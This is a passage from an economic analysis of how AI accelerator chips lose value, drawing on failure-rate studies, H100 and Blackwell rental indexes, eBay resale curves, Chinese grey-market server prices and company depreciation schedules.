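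Peak speed can also understate the gap. Rubin has about twice the peak speed per watt of the B200. But *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared racks of the two chips running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, and found that the Rubin rack did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt and 5 times as much per dollar. Faster memory and better links between chips probably account for much of the difference. Nvidia claims a larger gain, with ten times the inference throughput and a tenth of the cost per token, in an article republished by the reseller WWT.

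The test used early engineering samples of Rubin and only one model, so the final ratio may differ. Rubin's advantage was larger when compared with the B200 rack's performance in early 2025, because Nvidia and others had since improved the older rack's software. Stockpiled chips also benefit from such improvements, even if they are in storage while the software is developed.

How far an old chip has fallen behind depends on what it is used for. Rubin has probably made a stockpile obsolete for large-scale inference faster than the peak figures imply. Peak speed is a better guide for training, which keeps the arithmetic units busier.

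### How fast the world's stock grows

The world's computing power grows because each new chip is faster and because factories make more of them. Epoch AI estimates that capacity from all the major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). In its newest, lower estimate, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and now doubles every nine months.

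Even the slower rate is very fast. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than all the computing power Epoch AI had counted in the world at the end of 2023. This growth causes share dilution.

It also determines how long one generation can supply most of the installed computing power. In an analysis that ran to the end of 2024, Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips falls below half of Nvidia's total installed computing power about four years after its introduction. Volta, the generation of the V100, reached that point in 2021, and Ampere, the generation of the A100, in early 2024.

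Hopper, the generation of the H100, dropped below half of Nvidia's total sooner, about three years after its first sales. I estimate from Epoch AI's quarterly sales data that by the end of September 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4.6 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips and about 5.7 million of Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300. Three months earlier, Hopper was still slightly above half. At the end of September, it made up little more than a quarter of the total from all makers.

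None of these generations lost its share because its chips broke. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year, whether it assumed an average chip lifespan of three, five or nine years.

### How often chips break

The failure rate of electronic equipment usually starts high because defective units fail early. It then falls and stays low for years, and rises again as parts wear out. Some chip faults disappear after a restart and others need a repair, so only permanent failures remove chips from the stock.

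Meta published one of the most detailed failure records, covering 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori and colleagues, 2024) attributes 268 of the unplanned interruptions to the GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and errors in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. The other 48 had various causes, including chips that returned wrong answers without reporting an error.

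The chips had run for a combined 2,400 years or so, and Epoch AI calculated that they had one fault for every nine chip-years. That is about 11 faults a year for every 100 chips, or about 6 when counting each of the 148 faulty GPUs only once. Both figures are probably higher than the rate of permanent loss, because operators can often return a faulty chip to service.

The chips in this run were also less than two years old, so the count may include early failures but does not measure how often older chips fail.

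A second Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024), covers older chips and a longer period. It followed about 24,000 A100s in two clusters for 11 months, through 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. Large jobs were the most vulnerable, since a fault in any one of thousands of chips can stop the whole job. The Llama 3 run had about five GPU faults a day, even though a single chip with the same fault rate per chip would run for nine years between faults.

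Kokolis and colleagues classify failures by their effect on jobs, so their failure rate includes faults in networks and storage and does not measure how often chips fail permanently. They also found that a few bad machines, which they called lemons, repeatedly caused failures, and that large jobs failed much less often after engineers removed them. This gives stockpile owners a reason to test chips on arrival, while the supplier will still replace bad ones. Cao and colleagues did this with their second-hand V100s.

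Failures were more common on Titan, an older American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. A study of six years of its operation found one failure per 2.9 chip-years, or about 34 a year for every 100 chips, three times the rate in the Llama 3 run. Epoch AI notes that many failures in both records may have been repairable, so it treats the average time between failures in each as a lower bound on how long a chip lasts. For its own model, it assumes an average life of five years, about midway between the two.

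If all 11 yearly faults per 100 H100s were permanent, a stockpile of 10,000 H100s in constant use would shrink to about 7,000 working chips in three years. If speed per dollar improves 41% a year, the stockpile's original price would buy 2.8 times as much computing power after those three years. Breakdowns would have to destroy 64% of the chips to cut the stockpile's computing power by the same factor. Even at 30% improvement a year, they would have to destroy more than half.

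If chips failed at Titan's rate and every failure were permanent, the losses from breaking and from falling behind newer chips would be about equal. But Meta's records contain no evidence that recent chips fail that often, so AI chips appear to fall behind much faster than they break.

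## What rental prices show

Rent is the most direct measure of what a chip is worth at a given moment. A second-hand price includes the buyer's guesses about the rest of the chip's life, and a company sets a chip's book value in advance. An hourly renter pays only for that hour and could rent a newer chip instead. The rent therefore reflects how far the old chip has fallen behind on the work customers want done, which peak speeds measure only roughly.

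### Surveys, transactions and price lists

Two kinds of company rent out AI chips. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds are newer firms that specialise in AI chips. Customers can rent on demand, by the hour, or sign a contract for months or years. Most of the money goes through contracts, which the two sides negotiate privately, so the prices are not public.

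SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes the firm's monthly survey of more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of the prices they report for a one-year H100 contract, and checks the responses against records of actual deals, including some it arranged itself.

Other indexes use completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes one that covers H100s at neoclouds, gives more weight to high-volume rentals and adjusts unusually large deviations.

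Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted rates for 17 chip models, taking each provider's median for the month and then the median across providers. But it is possible that nobody paid those rates. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually hold their on-demand price constant for months while the share of chips in use rises and falls, then change it in one jump. Posted prices therefore often move after contract prices do.

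In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on the transaction index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes cautions that the two figures come from different data and dates. Prices within a single list can vary much more. On 5 November, Sarı found H200s listed from $2.09 an hour at the provider Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft, although the two offers may include different equipment.

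Indexes can also disagree about whether prices are rising or falling. SemiAnalysis publishes a second H100 series, an hourly average of market prices and survey answers that gives hyperscalers extra weight, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Between October 2025 and March 2026 this series fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while the firm's one-year contract price rose 38%, probably because on-demand providers ran out of H100s before they raised their prices. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. Since nobody could rent a chip at the on-demand price, the contract survey is the better measure of value for those months.

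Several of these publishers have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis sells its fuller data and helps AI companies find chips to rent. Silicon Data, another index publisher, also sells price data, and its web page for the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* announces investments by Bank of America and Citi. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, also speaks for Compute Exchange, a dealer in refurbished chips, in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. A dealer gains when buyers believe that old chips keep their value, which is a reason to compare the indexes with each other, though SemiAnalysis has also told its clients about falling rents.

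### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis's price history gives a range for each period. The table shows the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts, next to the composite.

| Period | One-year contract ($ per hour) | Composite ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.35 | 4.77 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
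| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | – |

Until October 2025, the H100's contract rent fell about as fast as the theory of vintages predicts. It dropped 44% in about two and a half years, or 21% a year, close to the 23% in the worked example.

The H100's rent levelled off in the autumn and then climbed, and by April 2026 it was 41% above its low. Most people in the market had expected it to keep falling, because Blackwell chips such as the B200 were arriving in large numbers and did the same work much more cheaply. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals ran to 2028. Renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

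The October transaction price of $2.74 suggests that the H100 kept most of this gain or added to it. The chip in the worked example, bought at the end of 2023, would earn about $0.83 an hour in 2026. Part of the difference arises because real rents also cover the network, the building, the staff and the chip's idle hours. But the H100's rent rose, whereas the example has rent falling every year.

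SemiAnalysis's contract prices put the rent for an H100 in April 2026 higher than at any time since early 2024, but still about a fifth below its early 2023 level. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses data from SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data to argue that an H100 rents for more than it did several years ago, which goes a little too far given the higher rents of early 2023.

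### Why rents rose

Demand grew faster than chip makers had planned for. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to software agents that work through long tasks in parallel. It also points to image and video generation, and to models with public weights that anyone can run on rented chips.

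Supply could not keep up with demand. CNAS says that electricity for data centres was the usual limit on growth in 2024 and 2025, and that the chips themselves became the limit in 2026. Two components were especially scarce.

Manufacturers cut the part of a chip that does the arithmetic from silicon discs called logic wafers. TSMC makes the wafers for the most advanced AI chips on its 3-nanometre production lines, which ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near 100% and sometimes above it, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

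Memory is the other component in short supply. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply of the ordinary kind, which servers also need. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. This kept still more chips off the rental market.

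CNAS attributes both shortages to chip makers' caution. They expanded after the pandemic shortage, then found that customers had placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. TSMC and the large memory makers therefore invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI was rising quickly.

These conditions match the case in the theory of vintages where new chips are scarce. Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centres because it could not buy new servers fast enough. AI companies renewed their leases on H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips never came back onto the market. The timing also fits, because H100 rents fell while power was the main limit and rose once chips became the main limit, although growing demand would have raised rents anyway.

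CNAS expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2026, and TSMC's chief executive has said supply will not meet demand until 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix thinks memory could stay scarce until 2030. These executives know much more about their factories than about how many chips customers will want.

SemiAnalysis describes the rise as self-reinforcing, because neoclouds that see rents climbing rush to secure more hardware, which tightens supply further. That kind of demand can also disappear quickly, since operators who order early only because they expect higher prices will stop doing so when prices level off.

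### Late 2026: high rents and the first cuts

The most recent rents come from several sources. The advertised rates are Sarı's medians for the first days of November.

| Chip | Advertised, early November 2026 ($ per hour) | Another recent reading ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.94 | – |
| H100 | 3.92 | 2.74 (transactions, 16 October) |
| H200 | 4.61 | about 6.50 (traded price, late November) |
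| B200 | 7.99 | 9.52 (implied price, 28 November) |
| B300 | 9.32 | 10.85 (implied price, 28 November) |

The implied prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200's traded price follows from a figure in a report on SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of AI chips.

In late November, SemiAnalysis sent its clients a note on SpaceX's chip rentals, which the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 described in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX had cut its price for Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what it charges large customers such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the price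 at which H200s had traded that Monday. The Taiwanese daily Liberty Times relied on the same note for 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), so the two reports count as one source for the SpaceX figures.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes an excess of supply that appeared within weeks. The same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for a way out of the rentals.

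The cuts are large, but prices were very high before them. A Blackwell chip at $10 to $12 still costs more than the median advertised B200. An H200 at $5 is also above the advertised median for that chip, and costs about two and a half times what it rented for in early March. Prices fell for only some chips. In the week to 28 November, the B300's implied price dropped 5.7%, but the B200's rose 4.7%, and the H100's and H200's also rose.

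Falling prices for AI services may be a more serious threat to rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sharply lowered token prices during 2026, while chip rents rose. Customers used far more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. Rents ultimately come out of what customers pay for tokens. An AI company can pay more to rent a chip while charging less per token only if it gets more tokens out of each chip-hour, or if investors cover the loss. Better software has raised output per chip, so rents can rise for a while even as token prices fall.

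### Comparing generations on one day

Comparing rents on a single date isolates the effect of age. The advertised medians are $0.99 for the V100 (Sarı's figure), $1.94 for its successor, the A100, $3.92 for the H100 and $7.99 for the B200, so each generation rents for about half as much as the next. The A100, H100 and B200 came out at two-year intervals, which implies a loss of about 30% for each year of age.

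Peak speed rose faster than this. The next table shows each chip's rent divided by its speed, relative to the H100. The speeds are the peak 8-bit figures and memory bandwidths from the engineering measurements.

| Chip | Rent | Peak speed | Rent ÷ peak speed | Memory bandwidth | Rent ÷ bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2.04 | 2.50 | 0.82 | 2.39 | 0.85 |

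Compared with an H100, customers pay about 60% more per operation on an A100 and about 18% less on a B200. If they cared only about arithmetic speed, rent per operation would be the same on every chip. The older A100's rent has therefore fallen less than its peak speed implies.

Memory explains part of the A100's premium, since the chip has fallen behind less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Per unit of bandwidth, the A100 rents for less than the H100. Another part may come from jobs too small to fill a faster chip, for which the hourly price matters more than the price per operation. The A100 median also mixes versions with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory, so small differences in this table mean little.

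For some work, the B200 looks cheaper than the H100. Temple 8, in the investment newsletter *The Architecture of the Future*, puts the B200 at about 12,305 tokens a second with 4-bit numbers, against roughly 3,000 for an H100. At these rents, a token from the B200 would cost half as much. Some customers still choose the H100 for training, where SemiAnalysis finds it can offer the best value, and others choose it because they can't get a B200. Sarı could confirm that a chip was available for 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings.

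The 30% yearly loss overstates the cost of buying early, because newer chips are also more expensive. A B200 costs about one and a half times as much as an H100, so a dollar spent on B200s earns about 36% more rent than a dollar spent on H100s. Measured by rent per dollar, the H100 falls behind by about 14% a year. The 14% figure is the right one for a stockpiler deciding whether to spend the same money on chips now or in two years, while the 30% figure is right for an owner comparing one old chip with one new chip, perhaps because there is room for only one.

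### Ageing and revaluation in the 2026 rise

The same-day comparison makes it possible to separate the effect of ageing on the H100's rent from revaluation, the rise in rents for chips of all ages. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the H100's one-year contract rent rose 41%, from $1.70 to $2.40. Six months of ageing at 30% a year would have lowered it by 16%, to about $1.42, so revaluation must have been about 69%.

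The accuracy of the split depends on the ageing rate, which changed during the shortage. The venture investor Tunguz tracked B200 rents on an index by Ornn, another publisher of compute prices. The B200's rent rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, and its premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. By these figures, the H200's rent rose 55%, from $2.03 to $3.15, but fell from 88% of the B200's rent to 64%.

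The B200 is roughly a year newer than the H200, so the market's discount for a year of age rose from 12% to 36% in a month and a half. If either rate is used instead of 30%, the revaluation of the H100 is still positive, at roughly 50% to 75%.

This departs from the simple theory, in which a shortage raises rents for old and new chips in nearly the same proportion. Rents did rise together at first. Li told theCUBE that on-demand rents at neoclouds for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15% to 20% since January. The B200's rent then rose faster than the other two. Tunguz links the jumps in its rent to the release of new models, and argues that the largest of these need more memory than older chips have. A shortage of chips that can run the newest models would mostly raise rents for the newest chips.

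Sarı's index by age group seems to show an even sharper division between older and newer chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand rent of chips from before 2020 fell 40%, from $1.77 to $1.06. The median rent of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose 19%, from $1.35 to $1.60, and that of chips from 2024 onwards rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

Much of the last figure comes from a change in which chips were counted. The four chips in the newest group are the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The group's November median is the midpoint between the MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. In October 2024 the B200 had barely begun to ship and the B300 and RTX 5090 were not yet on sale, so the starting figure probably describes the MI300X alone. If so, the MI300X's rent rose from $2.12 to $2.92, or about 38%. The middle group's $1.60 is the rent of the L40S,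 a cheaper Nvidia chip, so the H100's rent could double without changing that median.

The fall in rents for the oldest chips is harder to dismiss, because a shortage that raised the H100's rent by two-fifths in six months had no visible effect on rents for the V100 and its contemporaries. Those chips have too little memory for many current models, so customers who can't get a Blackwell chip will take an H100 or perhaps an A100, but few will take anything older. A shortage seems to raise rents only for chips that can substitute for the scarce ones. A stockpile held for seven or eight years may therefore be too old to help in the shortage it was meant for.

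### Beyond the rental market

Today's rents reflect a shortage, and the owner of a stockpile also needs to know what rents will be afterwards. Silicon Data publishes a forward curve, which estimates on-demand rents at later dates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the April 2026 curve showed long contracts were not always cheaper than renting by the hour, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of supply. By late November, SpaceX was asking less for H200s in early 2027 than they rented for that week. Neither the curve nor SpaceX's asking price should be read as a forecast, because expectations reversed within eight months and most of the market had been wrong about the H100 in 2025.

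Rents also leave out chips that never reach the market. Google uses many of its own chips itself, and SemiAnalysis finds that AI companies have taken most of the large new clusters for their own use. An owner who could rent out a chip for $2.74 an hour but keeps using it presumably values that use at no less than that, so the rent is a minimum estimate of what these chips are worth to their owners. But when nobody will rent a very old model, its listings disappear, and the remaining prices overstate the value of its generation.

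The rent on a chip is the income its owner gives up by keeping it in storage. Before running costs, an owner of ten thousand idle H100s would have given up about $149 million over a year at the October 2025 contract rate, and about $240 million at the October 2026 transaction price. Idle chips lose the most rent during a shortage, so that is when an owner saving them for a worse emergency has the strongest reason to rent them out. Rents in 2026 reflect a shortage in which TSMC's factories were running at full capacity, so they are almost no guide to what an H100 would be worth if those factories stopped.

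## What resale prices show

Unlike rents, resale prices reflect how long buyers expect an old chip to stay useful. The owner of a stockpile can also use them to estimate what it would sell for.

### Two curves from eBay listings

The best price histories for old chips come from Cao and colleagues, who collected eBay listings for two Nvidia models. The V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory came out in May 2018 at $10,000, and the A100 with 40 gigabytes in May 2020 at $12,000. By March 2026 the V100 had fallen to $60, a loss of 99.4%, and the A100 to $1,900, a loss of 84.2%.

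They fitted each chip's prices to the curve

P(t) = P₀ × exp[−(t/τ)^β],

where P₀ is the launch price and t is the time since release in months. The parameter τ sets the time scale, because at t = τ the price is always 37% of the launch price. The parameter β sets the shape. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage of its price every month, and if β is above 1 the percentage grows with age. The V100's estimates are τ = 48.3 months and β = 2.43, and the A100's are τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66.

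The table shows the share of the launch price that each curve implies, next to the hypothetical chip from the worked example, which improved 30% a year.

| Years since release | V100 | A100 | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% ($8,330) | 99% ($11,850) | 51% |
| 4 | 37% ($3,730) | 73% ($8,800) | 24% |
| 6 | 7% ($715) | 13% ($1,540) | 9% |

The three columns differ widely after two years but are fairly close after six. The two-year figures for the real chips are extrapolations, because listings appear only three or four years after a chip's release, when data centres start to sell. The 99% figure is therefore not evidence that an A100 kept its price for two years.

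The A100's steep curve may also reflect more than age. The chip turned three in May 2023, during the H100 shortage, which probably held the A100's price up for a while. This is Hall's problem again, because a curve fitted to one model can't separate the chip's age from the state of the market. The H100 sold for $18,500 in March 2026, when it was about three and a half years old. That is 62% of a $30,000 purchase price, while the two curves give 49% and 85% at that age, so neither is much help in predicting how the next chip will lose value.

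Listing prices also differ from what buyers pay. Cao and colleagues bought V100s for $215 each in May 2024, when the fitted curve gives about $715, and for $170 each in July. A seller on eBay can ask any price, and a chip sold singly costs more than one sold in a batch of a hundred. Listings also leave out private sales from data centres to brokers.

Memory had a large effect on price. In March 2026, an A100 with 80 gigabytes cost $5,800, three times as much as the 40-gigabyte version, although the two do arithmetic at the same speed. Buyers of old chips seem to pay more for chips that can hold larger models.

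### What a $60 chip can still do

The 128-chip cluster that Cao and colleagues built from used parts cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100. They used it to run Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger model is far too big for the 16 gigabytes of memory on one V100, so they divided its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, among the chips, with at least one layer on each. Each chip computes its part and passes only the result to the next, so the links have to carry about 3 gigabytes a second, and the V100's links can carry 300.

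This worked, but slowly. On long prompts with short answers, the 128 V100s produced 1,512 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model, against 37,045 for a system of eight B200s. One B200 matched the output of about 390 V100s, although its peak 16-bit speed is only 18 times as high. With the smaller model, it matched about 36.

Cao and colleagues calculate that the V100s produce 3.2 times as many tokens per second for each dollar of hardware as the B200s. But they use the price of the bare V100s, $7,680, and the price of a complete B200 system, $600,000. A complete V100 cluster cost about $22,000 in March 2026. At that price, the V100s' advantage falls to about 11%.

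Electricity matters more. Over three years, Cao and colleagues put the cost of a million tokens from the larger model at $0.26 on V100s, $0.18 on B200s and $0.07 on second-hand A100s, at the American price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the Chinese price of 5.6 cents, the cost was $0.12 on V100s, $0.17 on B200s and $0.06 on A100s. These figures again leave out the rest of the V100 cluster. Including it would make the V100s more expensive than the B200s even in China, though they would still be cheaper for short prompts with long answers.

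The published electricity cost for the V100 may also be too low, because it implies that each chip draws about 70 watts, though it is rated for 300. A chip does draw less than its maximum while it waits for others in a long line. But at full power, American electricity alone would cost about $0.85 per million tokens, nearly as much as the $0.88 that the cloud company Together AI charged.

The V100 is close to the end of its economic life for large models, and nearly all of its 99.4% loss in value, to a price of $60, seems to come from obsolescence rather than wear. The cluster, built from screened chips, had 58 incidents in a year of operation. Eight required new hardware, and only one of those was a failed GPU. The other 50 needed a reset.

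The cluster is much less suitable for training, because chips exchange far more data during training and one failure can set back weeks of work. Very old chips could therefore keep small models running in an emergency but would be a poor reserve for training new ones.

### Who would buy an old chip

Nvidia has answered doubts about the lifespan of its chips by pointing to the second-hand market, where older chips find new uses. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a late-2025 Princeton CITP note, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar accepts the logic that chips can move from training to inference and then to other scientific and business computing. But he thinks this supports high resale prices only if the market meets several conditions.

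There would have to be enough buyers for used chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was above $115 billion a year, and Kshirsagar thinks the businesses that might want them are a much smaller market. Most companies that use AI rent computing power and don't want to own the chips.

Those buyers would also have to buy up each generation before the next one arrived. Kshirsagar compares chips with Tesla's cars, whose used prices fell 25% to 30% a year after the company cut the price of new ones. Nvidia doesn't cut its prices, but releasing a chip that does more work for the money has a similar effect. The effect is greater in a data centre short of power.

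A healthy resale market should come with healthy rents, because renting is the alternative to buying a used chip. Kshirsagar cited rents of $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100 on 17 December 2025, and concluded that renters were paying little more than running costs. That was an overstatement even then. Electricity costs about $0.11 an hour in the worked example, and the building, network and staff seem unlikely to account for most of the other $2 of the H100's rent.

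Rents then rose through 2026, so the market passed this test. Kshirsagar had assumed that supply would grow faster than demand, but for most of the year demand grew faster.

The resale market has not yet faced a real glut, so it is unclear whether it could absorb one. The V100 is some evidence that it couldn't, since its price fell by about two-thirds between July 2024 and March 2026 despite a shortage of newer chips.

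Kshirsagar's last point has held up best. A used chip is useless without power, cooling, networking and people who know how to run it, so the firms able to buy used chips are largely the firms that would be selling them. In the V100 cluster, each $60 chip needed about $110 of other used equipment in March 2026, including special circuit boards to hold it. The builders also wrote their own software to get useful speed from the chips. A small research group managed this for 128 chips, but a government trying to sell 100,000 would need buyers with empty data centres.

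### Why few chips change hands

Second-hand prices are based on few sales, partly because owners have better uses for their chips. At the March 2026 contract rent of $2.35 an hour, an H100 in constant use brought in about $20,600 a year, while a buyer would pay $18,500 for the bare chip. The rent also has to cover the server, the building and the staff, but an owner who already had those had little reason to sell. Large companies tend to move old chips to less demanding work and sell them only when they want the space or power.

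Chips built into racks can also be harder to resell. Nvidia's Rubin racks and liquid-cooled B200 racks are hard to break up and sell chip by chip, so a buyer has to take the whole system and have a building that can power and cool it.

Export rules exclude some of the most eager buyers. American law bars the sale of the B300 to China, and on 16 November 2026 a new rule also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale soon afterwards. The dealer GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. Other owners kept their chips and looked for new customers. The head of the firm Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity into the United States, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres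 look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

With so few sales, a quoted price is a poor guide to the value of a large stockpile. The chips on the market are often ones their owners no longer want, so prices may understate what a typical working chip is worth. But an owner who tried to sell 10,000 at once would probably get less than the quoted price for most of them.

### Grey-market prices in China

China is the clearest case of resale under scarcity, because export controls cut buyers off from the normal supply. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that a server with eight B200s sold there for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the standard price. The next table covers the eight-chip B300 server, a more advanced model released that autumn.

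| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000 (implied) | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from Reuters, for which Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) interviewed four anonymous industry sources. The widely repeated claim that prices more than doubled in the first half of 2026 comes from the Financial Times, which interviewed Chinese chip traders in June. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* and OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* both repeat that report. The June ratio is a range because Reuters and the Financial Times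 give different American prices.

The American price rose 10% between late 2025 and April, while the Chinese price rose 75%, so almost all of the Chinese increase was specific to that market. Pan and colleagues' sources linked it to the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Traders told the Financial Times that Taiwan and Malaysia, both common transit points, had tightened their checks.

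Prices rose much further in the autumn. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million on 9 November, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported up to $3.4 million on 26 November. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a price of $3 million from the South China Morning Post. Resellers in Shenzhen said the B300 was out of stock, so the $3 million may have been closer to an asking price than to what buyers were paying. In the second half of November, B300 rents rose almost 10% in China, while American rents had been falling since October.

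Prices of older chips rose too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that servers with the A100, by then a six-year-old chip, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Digital Citizen's *China’s Nvidia Black Market Prices Surge as Chip Smuggling Routes Close* gives the price before the rise, in late 2025, as about 200,000 yuan. If these servers held eight chips, as most A100 servers do, the price per chip rose from about $3,700 to $10,000, including a share of the rest of the server. The earlier price is in line with what Cao and colleagues found on the open market, and the later one is close to the A100's launch price.

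Over the same half-year, the A100 server tripled in price and the B300 server doubled. In the American rental market the newest chips had gained most, but 方 reports that by December Chinese buyers who couldn't get a B300 were turning to the H200, the H100 and the A100. A stockpile of old chips in China would have gained value in the kind of emergency it was meant for, even as the chips fell further behind newer ones.

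Grey-market prices are a rough measure of this gain. They include a premium for the smuggler's legal risk, and traders benefit from talk of scarcity. But Nvidia does not repair or support these servers, which should make them worth less than legal ones.

The high prices also depend on policy. In April, a B300 server rented in China for as much as 190,000 yuan a month, so a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would have needed about three years of rent to recover that price, not counting running costs. President Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer hardware is out. Legal imports would remove most of the premium, possibly before the buyer broke even.

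## What owners and lenders assume

Large owners hold most of the world's computing power but rarely sell their chips, so second-hand prices are weak evidence about their fleets. Their accounts are another source, because each company has to estimate how long its chips will be useful, and its reported profit depends on that estimate. Banks that accept chips as collateral make a similar estimate and can lose money if it is too optimistic.

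### Book lives in company accounts

A few years ago, the large technology companies commonly used a book life of three or four years for servers. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an article for investors, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened it since, most more than once. The table also includes two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. It shows the book lives used in 2025, except for Microsoft's, which applied in the year to June 2026.

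| Company | Book life of servers | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2024, then cut to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Top of the range raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2023 |
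| Nebius | 4 years | – |

In the same month, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its equipment and Meta lengthened its own estimate, although both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. Amazon cited the "increased pace of technology development" in AI. It also recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to filings quoted by Hudson Labs, a financial research company. *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, by Elder in the Financial Times, reports that longer asset lives also raised Alphabet's expected earnings by about $3 billion in 2023.

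Cooper does not think the difference between Amazon and Meta proves either wrong, because two companies can have different plans for the same chip. But the reason Amazon gave also applies to Meta.

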